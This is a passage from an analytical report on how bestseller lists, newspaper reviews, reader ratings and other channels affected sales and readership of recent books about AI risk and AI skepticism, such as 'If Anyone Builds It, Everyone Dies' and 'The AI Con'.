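The comparison works only if the omissions were accidental. The two groups had similar genres and prices, which suggests that the omissions were. But the *Times* can exclude bulk orders from its count, and sales of a book left off the list for that reason would fall faster afterward, making the list's effect on sales look larger than it was. The *Times* printed each list about three weeks after the sales it ranked, which reduces this problem because a one-week spike would have passed by then.

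Sorensen also followed 799 of the novels through their first six months, predicting each week's sales from the previous week's and from that book's usual rate of decline. A first appearance on the list raised the share of sales a book kept from one week to the next by 8.7 percentage points, so a novel that normally kept 70% would have kept nearly 79%. Further weeks on the list had no detectable effect, and neither did dropping off it. Shops discount and display a bestseller for as long as it is listed, so this suggests that buyers were responding to the news that the book was popular.

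The news mattered most when it was surprising. Established authors gained nothing measurable, while the 11 first-time authors who made the list gained an average of 35 points.

Sorensen calculates that this means 13.7% more sales over a year for an average listed book and 57% more for a debut. Both figures appear too high, because the formula in his footnote gives the extra copies as a share of first-week sales, not of the year's. A debut that sold 1,000 copies in its first week, and then 70% as many each week as the week before, would sell about 3,330 in a year. A 35-point gain in the fourth week would add about 570 copies, which is 57% of first-week sales but only 17% of the year's. The same correction reduces the average book's gain to about 4%.

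Neither version counts any benefit to the paperback or to the author's next book, which could be larger.

### What a newspaper review adds

In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (2010), Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen studied 244 hardcover novels that the *Times* had reviewed at full length. They counted a review as bad if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were positive. They compared each novel's sales just after the review with its earlier sales, which avoids comparing reviewed books with unreviewed ones.

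| Author's earlier books | Sales after a good review | Sales after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Up 41% | Up 45% |
| Two to nine | Up 32% | Up 15%, but possibly no change |
| Ten or more | Up 52% | Down 15%, but possibly no change |

The evidence that bad reviews affect sales differently for unknown and famous authors is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone. The 45% gain for unknown authors passes only a loose test of statistical significance, and the 15% loss for famous authors, which comes from 23 books, doesn't pass even that.

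Sales of one novel in the study, *Fierce People*, more than quadrupled after an unambiguously bad review. Berger and colleagues also had sales by city for 33 of the books. Sales of these books jumped more in New York, where more people read the *Times*, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the increase.

Researchers who think a bad review can help a book by telling people it exists tested this in two experiments. In the first, 252 people read a good or bad review of either a forthcoming John Grisham thriller or a book the researchers had invented. People asked right away were less willing to buy either book after a bad review. After a delay, the bad review still hurt Grisham's book but no longer hurt the invented one. In the second experiment, with 137 people, a bad review made people slightly more willing to buy the invented book than no review did. Reviews seemed to have an effect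 partly because they made people more aware of the book.

A newer study, Reimers and Waldfogel's *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information* (2021), also covers nonfiction. It tracked daily Amazon sales ranks for 8,770 titles in 2018, converted the ranks into approximate sales, and looked for a sudden jump when a review appeared. A *Times* review raised sales by 55% over the next five days, or by about 80% if the newspaper also put the book on its list of recommendations.

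The effect mostly disappeared after about two weeks, so sales rose only 2.2% over the whole year, or 4.3% with a recommendation. Reviews in five other large American newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, raised sales by about 12% for ten days and had no clear effect over the year.

Reimers and Waldfogel didn't measure hostile reviews separately, since a book that the *Times* didn't recommend may still have had a kind review. They left out magazines, and also trade journals because few ordinary readers see them. The Publishers Weekly website had about 2 million visits in December 2018, compared with about 300 million for the *Times*. Amazon sold less than half of the country's print books.

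Online ratings don't seem to have made newspaper critics less influential. Reimers and Waldfogel tested this using the *Times*'s annual lists of 100 notable books. The effect of a *Times* review on those books' sales was roughly constant from 2004 to 2016 and more than doubled in 2018. But the *Times* admired these books, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of bad reviews.

### Reader reviews, book clubs and social media

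*The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales* (Chevalier and Mayzlin, 2006) compares sales of the same books at two online shops with different customer reviews, to separate the effect of reviews from the quality of the book. If reviews affect sales, a bad review posted on only one site should lower sales there relative to the other, since the book and its advertising are the same on both.

"The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales: Online Book Reviews" compared reviews and sales ranks for 2,387 books on Amazon and Barnes & Noble's site in May 2003, and again three months and a year later for those still available. Over the first three months, better reviews on one site generally went with higher relative sales there. In most of the samples, one-star reviews mattered more than five-star reviews, which makes sense because authors can arrange praise for their own books but can't prevent complaints.

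Chevalier and Mayzlin illustrate the size of the effect with a book ranked 500th on Amazon that has four five-star reviews. Replacing one of those reviews with a one-star review would reduce its sales by about 20 copies a week. This estimate assumes that the two sites' customers have the same tastes. The results over a full year were mixed, possibly because Amazon had deleted some reviews in the meantime.

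In the 2018 data, a 10% higher star rating, such as 4.4 instead of 4.0, raised a typical book's sales by about 6%. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Times* reviews introduce people to new books, whereas shoppers usually see star ratings only once they are on a book's page. MIRI's request for Amazon reviews on publication day could therefore have helped persuade people who had already heard of the book, but it probably brought in few others.

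Ratings can sell a book even when they contain little information about it. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analyzed 624,320 reader reviews and found that they contain up to ten times more information about the reviewer than about the book.

Oprah Winfrey's book club had a far larger effect than the *Times* list. Sorensen estimated that sales rose to about seven times the previous week's level when Winfrey announced a choice. His sample contained few of these books, and in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2004) he was reluctant to give a number, saying only that the effect was "many times bigger" than the list's. Garthwaite (2014), in *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, found that such endorsements also raised sales of the author's other books. The endorsements didn't increase the total number of books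 sold, so they seem to have moved readers from one book to another.

The evidence on social media is weaker. Publishers Weekly's *TikTok Uncertainty Prompts the Book Business to Envision an Even Better Future* (2025) reports that Circana linked about 59 million American print sales in 2024 to BookTok, the part of TikTok where people discuss books. That is around 8% of the market, but some of those readers would have bought the books anyway. The writers the magazine names as beneficiaries, such as Colleen Hoover, are novelists. BookNet Canada's *The real impact of #BookTok on book sales* (2022) attributed 17% of Canadian book purchases that year to a recommendation or review of any kind.

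None of these studies measures how podcasts or prizes affect sales, so they don't show how many copies Yudkowsky and Soares sold through their interviews, or how many *Empire of AI* sold through its awards.

### What the studies predict for the AI books

Yudkowsky and Soares were first-time trade authors whose book got a hostile *Times* review and a place on the list. If the figures for novels applied to it, the review would have raised sales by about 45% for a week. The review appeared 20 days before publication, so it could only have added pre-orders. The only reported count of pre-orders, some weeks before publication, was around 5,000, or under 400 a week since mid-May. A 45% increase would have added fewer than 200 copies.

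Even that estimate is doubtful. Berger and colleagues studied only novels, left out articles that covered several books, and needed sales from before the review for comparison. They would have excluded Stephen Marche's article for all three reasons. In the study's first experiment, a bad review stopped hurting an unknown book only after a delay, but someone reading Marche online could decide against a pre-order immediately.

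The *Times* list was online by September 25, near the end of the book's second week, so most of its effect should have come in the third. The book sold at most 3,693 copies in the second week. A gain like that of debut novelists would therefore have added at most about 1,300 copies in the third week, and a gain like that of an average listed novel at most about 320. Third-week sales were below 3,735, which is consistent with either gain or with none.

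Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* got favorable trade reviews but has no documented place on the bestseller list, so it should have gained no sales from the list. None of these studies estimates the effect of trade reviews on sales, which could be considerable if they lead shops and libraries to order a book. Marche's article also covered *The AI Con*, 15 weeks after the book came out. If the book was then selling 200 copies a week, a gain of 40% or 45% would have been 80 or 90 copies.

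In a side analysis of nonfiction, Sorensen found signs that bestsellers took sales from unlisted books on similar subjects, although his nonfiction data were sparse. For novels, he found the reverse. If the nonfiction pattern holds for AI books, *The AI Con* may have lost a few buyers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Judging by these studies, the *Times* helped the doom book more than the skeptical one, probably by somewhere between a few hundred copies and the low thousands. But it seems to have had little to do with the doom book's strong first-week sales. The list can't have caused the sales that put the book on it, and the review probably added a small fraction of the 5,000 or more copies sold that week.

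The sales fit this prediction but can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many copies the book would have sold without the review or the list. MIRI's pre-order campaign, the *Times* profile of Yudkowsky and the excerpt in *The Atlantic* also came at around the same time. Sales by city might help, since a jump in New York just after August 27 would suggest that the review raised sales. But MIRI was also planning subway posters in Washington or New York, which could have caused the same jump.

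A single comparison between a listed and an unlisted book can mislead. Jonathan Cahn's *The Avatar* ranked just above Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the Publishers Weekly chart but, like the omitted novels in Sorensen's study, was missing from the *Times* list. The next week it sold 6,265 copies, while Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which had made the list, sold fewer than 3,694. This is more likely because Cahn's book was past its opening rush and theirs had just used up four months of pre-orders than because making the list hurts sales.

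## Who read the books

No published survey appears to profile the people who bought these books. The closest is a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026, who answered questions about the risk from AI before and after the talk. People who attend an author's talk are an unusual group, and some of them had probably not read the book.

The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from online ratings and reviews, library catalogs, translations issued by foreign publishers, and a few well-known people who mentioned reading the books.

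### Reader ratings

Members of Goodreads, which Amazon owns, can rate a book from one to five stars without showing that they bought or finished it. The figures for *More Everything Forever* come from the Goodreads page *Adam Becker*, and the others come from each book's own page on the site.

| Book | Source and date | Ratings | Average | Five stars | One or two stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
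| *Empire of AI* | Goodreads, autumn 2026 | 17,469 | 4.01 | 35% | 7% |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Goodreads, March 2026 | 5,301 | 3.97 | 36% | 9% |
| *More Everything Forever* | Goodreads, August 2026 | 2,303 | 4.23 | No figure found | No figure found |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Goodreads, May 2026 | 2,269 | 3.90 | 26% | 5% |
| *The AI Con* | Goodreads, January 2026 | 1,213 | 3.74 | 27% | 12% |

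The lead of *Empire of AI* looks larger in the table than it is because the rating counts come from different dates. In March 2026 it had 8,989 ratings on Goodreads, about 1.7 times as many as Yudkowsky and Soares's doom book. *The AI Con*, the doom book's main rival, had 1,323 in February, according to the Goodreads page *Emily M. Bender*. The doom book had about four times as many, although it came out four months later. No counts were found for *Taming Silicon Valley* or *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, and no comparable set of Amazon ratings was found for any of the books.

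Readers ranked the two main books in the opposite order from critics. Most reviewers liked *The AI Con*, but it has the lowest average reader rating in the table. The doom book did better with Goodreads members than with newspapers and magazines.

The average ratings mostly measure whether each book pleased the people who were willing to try it, so they are weak evidence of what readers in general think of doom or skepticism. The people who rate a book first chose to read it and then chose to give an opinion. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is nonsense usually won't buy a $30 book about it, and someone who loves chatbots usually won't buy *The AI Con*.

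The US Apple Books store has far fewer ratings. In 2026 the doom book had 78 there, averaging 4.7, *Empire of AI* had 85, averaging 4.2, and *The AI Con* had 10, averaging 4.3. One more one-star rating would lower the average for *The AI Con* to 4.0. All three customer reviews on the doom book's page are enthusiastic, and two of the reviewers call it required reading for more or less everyone.

The number of ratings is also a poor measure of sales. The doom book had 5,301 ratings on Goodreads in March, which implies about 21,000 readers if one in four rated it, or about 106,000 if one in twenty did. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably differs between books. The doom book had about eight times as many ratings as *The AI Con* on Apple but only four times as many on Goodreads, so at least one of those ratios must differ from the ratio of their sales.

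Many readers also never bought a copy. One early Goodreads reviewer of the doom book got a free copy from the publisher, and MIRI later offered 1,000 free Amazon e-books. In June 2026, Apple was selling *The AI Con* for $1.99, while the other two books cost $13.99 and $14.99. A discount that deep attracts buyers who may never open the book.

Goodreads may undercount Bender and Hanna's readers in particular. By October 2025 *The AI Con* had 169 reviews on StoryGraph, a smaller competitor, compared with 261 on Goodreads three months later. Readers who distrust large technology companies may prefer StoryGraph because Amazon owns Goodreads. This is a guess, since there are no StoryGraph figures here for the doom book.

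### Early and late readers of the doom book

In December 2025 the doom book had 3,169 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 4.03. Subtracting those from the March figures isolates the people who rated it in between:

| | Up to December 2025 | December 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,169 | 2,132 |
| Average | 4.03 | 3.88 |
| Five stars | 40% | 30% |
| Three or four stars | 51% | 60% |
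| One or two stars | 8% | 10% |

Later readers were less enthusiastic, but few hated the book, as one would expect if supporters bought it first and more ordinary readers followed. Three reviews from the first two days after publication, all favorable, came from accounts that had reviewed nothing else by December. MIRI had asked supporters for Goodreads reviews that week, so these reviewers may have joined in response, though there is no proof that they did.

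New ratings also fell much more slowly than print sales. The book got about two-thirds as many ratings in its second three months as in its first, although weekly sales had probably dropped by about half after one week. People evidently kept reading it through the winter, but they may not have kept buying it at the same pace, since someone who pre-ordered in June could have finished it in February.

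*Empire of AI* averaged about 900 new ratings a month up to March 2026 and roughly 1,400 a month from then until the autumn. It won the National Book Critics Circle prize in March, which could explain some of the increase. The faster pace is the best available sign that Hao's book found a larger readership in the long run than Yudkowsky and Soares's, although theirs had the bigger documented launch week.

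*AI Snake Oil* had 2,126 ratings on Goodreads in March 2026 and gained 143 more by May. That is about 70 a month, down from an average of nearly 120 a month in its first year and a half. A book can gain readers at that rate for years without coming near a weekly bestseller list.

### What reviewers wrote about themselves

Yudkowsky already had a following on Goodreads. His author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists 1,964 followers, compared with 32 for Bender and 311 for Becker. His Harry Potter fan fiction had 18,559 ratings when the doom book had 4,706. Bender had few earlier readers there, and *The AI Con* accounts for 94% of the ratings of Bender's books.

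But many of the doom book's Goodreads reviewers were not followers. One admitted that much of it went over their head but understood the scenarios and found them fascinating. Another was skeptical of Yudkowsky but gave the book five stars, reasoning that even a 2% chance that he was right would justify more safety research. A Russian-language reviewer joked that the book's publication was one of the scariest real consequences of the AI boom. A reviewer who had worked in AI for more than three decades could hardly finish the book because its arguments seemed to rely entirely on invented stories.

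Reviewers of *The AI Con* and *Empire of AI* wrote more often about work, politics and their dislike of technology billionaires. One reader of *Empire of AI* had lost a well-paid technical writing job to AI a few months earlier. Another, who called herself an "AI" hater, already knew much of what Hao reported, but not about the poorly paid people who label training data.

Some of the low ratings came from readers sympathetic to the authors' views. One agreed with Hao completely but gave up on *Empire of AI* because they found it too biased. Another wanted to like *The AI Con* but couldn't tell whether Bender and Hanna think AI will replace jobs, and accused them of confusing power looms, which weave, with water frames, which spin. That reader also recommended three other critical books, including *More Everything Forever*, so a low rating for a skeptical book doesn't necessarily mean the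 reader has stopped being skeptical of AI.

Readers of *AI Snake Oil* seem to have been more interested in practical guidance. A software specialist declined to rate the book because it was for beginners. A scientist, apparently retired, who had built a predictive system that is still running, wanted more on how to test such systems. One reader thought the book should be required reading for anyone in a position of power.

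The Goodreads reviews come from a few dozen people who like writing reviews, and Goodreads chooses which ones to display first. They help show what kinds of reader each book had, but they aren't useful for estimating how many readers were of each kind.

### Libraries and classrooms

Both main rivals had starred reviews in journals that librarians read, which gave librarians good reason to order the books. The doom book and *Empire of AI* are available on Libby, an app for borrowing e-books and audiobooks from libraries, but Libby's pages don't show the number of copies or the length of the waiting lists. The international catalog WorldCat has a record for the doom book, but no count of the libraries that hold it was found.

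Individual library catalogs are easier to find but less informative. East Carolina University has the doom book, and Northeastern University lists *More Everything Forever* as an e-book. University libraries buy many well-publicized books, so owning a copy is weak evidence that any student read it.

Library staff also recommend books. In July 2025, the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Reads* (2025) praised *Empire of AI* for its plain writing and careful sourcing, and called Hao a journalist to trust on the business of AI. Such a recommendation can reach the people who choose books for many small public libraries, so it may have more influence than one reader's opinion.

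*AI Snake Oil* has the clearest route into classrooms of the university press books. De Gruyter Brill, an academic publisher, has offered it online since September 2025 as separate chapter files for institutions with a license. A lecturer at a university with a license can assign one chapter without asking students to buy anything, and BookScan would not count that reading.

The fifth chapter, on whether AI threatens human existence, would be an obvious choice. The technology writer Timothy Lee liked it best, and the economist Jason Furman called it "masterful" on Goodreads. Students who read only that chapter would learn the doom argument from two of its critics.

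Other evidence connects the book with universities. Greg Epstein, Harvard's humanist chaplain, recommended it on the university's news site and recalled that Hao had recommended Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter at a webinar. Vij reviewed it from Stanford, and John Warner praised it in *Inside Higher Ed*, a news site for people who work in colleges.

No known syllabus or campus-wide reading program includes any of the seven books. The evidence suggests that *AI Snake Oil* suits teaching and that people at universities liked it, but it doesn't show how often anyone taught it.

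The doom book and *The AI Con* reached campuses in other ways. Harvard's science division, its library and the local bookshop hosted Soares's talk, and MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups. Bender and Hanna appeared on the podcast *Teaching in Higher Ed* in June 2025. Its listeners were teachers deciding what to do about chatbots, and a skeptical book is of more immediate use to them than one about extinction.

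### Politicians, professions and campaigners

The best evidence that legislators read any of the books is MIRI's statement that unnamed members of Congress found the doom book valuable, but a member could say that out of politeness after reading only a staff summary. No known speech or hearing record quotes either of the two main rival books.

The doom book's known readers in national security are former officials. They include Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, and Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear security. Both endorsed the book for MIRI after reading advance copies that the institute had sent out, so their endorsements don't show who sought out the book on their own.

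Policymakers, from city officials to the United Nations, frequently consult Bender about AI too, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emily M. Bender*. They consult her as an expert, though, and may never have read *The AI Con*.

Furman's opinions are better documented, because he said publicly what he thought of two of the books. He chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and posts Goodreads reviews of almost everything he reads. He liked the account of AI hype in *AI Snake Oil* but thought Narayanan and Kapoor compared machines with perfection instead of the real alternative, which for a flawed bail algorithm is an overworked human judge. He also objected to their comparison of Kenyan data workers' wages with engineers' salaries, arguing that what matters to the workers is how much they could earn in other jobs.

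Furman, an influential reader, evidently admired both kinds of book without adopting either position. He enjoyed the doom book and its parables, but it didn't convince him. He found it hard to imagine one AI going from slightly ahead of its rivals to massively ahead within months, a step he considered essential to the book's argument.

Reviews in professional publications give some idea of readers outside politics and technology. Mark Huntington reviewed the doom book for *Family Medicine* in July 2026, and a website for British family doctors had reviewed it earlier. On the skeptical side, LLRX, which serves legal researchers, covered both *The AI Con* and *AI Snake Oil*, and an association of Canadian university teachers covered *The AI Con*. Each review may reflect only which books reached one editor, so these examples don't show that doctors prefer doom books or that lawyers prefer skeptical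 ones.

Labor groups are a more natural readership for *The AI Con*, which covers strikes and worse jobs at length. Bender and Hanna promoted it on *Democracy at Work*, a left-wing program about the economy, and on *Against the Grain*, a show on the California radio station KPFA. No union or writers' group is known to have bought copies for its members or officially adopted the book.

The film director Kathryn Bigelow was reading the doom book in October 2025, according to a *Guardian* interview that MIRI (2025) shared. A campaign hopes for readers like her because one film can reach more people than any of these books has. MIRI publicized such readers, so the doom book's public list of notable readers is longer than it would be if both sides had looked equally hard for them.

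### Translations, audio and podcasts

The doom book has at least six translations published or scheduled. 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese ones due in March and April 2026. *Empire of AI* has at least four translations. Apple Books sells it in Spanish, Polish and Hungarian, and Goodreads lists a Portuguese edition.

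The Spanish edition of *The AI Con*, *La estafa de la IA*, had no ratings on Goodreads in February 2026, which isn't surprising because the site is mostly in English. No translation of *AI Snake Oil* has turned up, but that could easily be because the listings are incomplete.

A translation shows that a foreign publisher expected a book to sell, but not that it sold. Publishers often buy rights because a book made a bestseller list, so the doom book's place on the *New York Times* list probably gave it an advantage abroad that *The AI Con* didn't have.

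Both main rivals came out as audiobooks, published in Britain by Penguin, but no listening figures are available for either. The press page of Bender and Hanna's site, The AI Con, lists interviews with public radio in San Francisco and Australia and with podcasts, including the academic *New Books Network*, the literary *Maris Review*, and several left-wing and technology shows. These outlets suggest an audience of teachers, academics, book lovers and people on the political left.

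Yudkowsky and Soares reached a broader audience. Yudkowsky discussed AI on Ezra Klein's podcast, which Furman listened to after finishing the book. Yudkowsky also appears in a documentary by Daniel Roher that Sundance and SXSW selected. MIRI counted millions of views of the authors' interviews, but someone who watches a two-hour conversation about extinction may feel no need to read a 250-page book on it.

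### Did the same people read both kinds?

Goodreads' *Emily M. Bender Similar authors* page lists writers whom Bender's readers also read. The list includes Narayanan, Becker and Hao, as one would expect, but also Yudkowsky and Reid Hoffman, the investor and AI enthusiast whose book *Superagency* Bender gave one star.

A few people reviewed books from both groups, including Furman and a prolific Goodreads reviewer who writes as Manny. Manny disliked both main rivals. He or she compared *The AI Con* to racist propaganda, with AI as the target, and complained that it dismissed decades of progress in computer chess by denying that chess has anything to do with intelligence. Manny also faulted the doom book for underrating how well chatbots already reason about ethics. Someone who thinks well of AI has reasons to reject both books, so people who read both aren't necessarily undecided between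 them.

Johnson's AI book club read both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Hao's *Empire of AI*. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, found the doom book easy to read and enjoyable, though less visceral than warnings about nuclear war. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* calls Hao's book a tremendous piece of journalism. Clubs like this choose a subject and read its best-known books, whatever side they are on.

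Overlap among readers of the skeptical books seems much greater. Bender gave five stars to both Becker's and Hao's books. The reviewer for a Kentucky newspaper recommended *AI Snake Oil* in January 2025 and *The AI Con* that September. A Goodreads member called Trevor, who had never used ChatGPT, reviewed *The AI Con* favorably and then *Empire of AI* seven months later, and attacked effective altruism in both reviews.

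*Empire of AI* may be the book that the two readerships most often share. Apple lists it as a related title on its page for the doom book. Apple doesn't list *The AI Con* there, but does on the page for *Empire of AI*. It doesn't say whether it bases these suggestions on customers' purchases or on the books' subjects.

The Goodreads list of similar authors is the only evidence of overlap that covers more than a handful of readers, and it gives no numbers. It also compares authors rather than individual books, so some of the Bender readers who "also read" Yudkowsky may have read his Harry Potter fan fiction but not the book about extinction.
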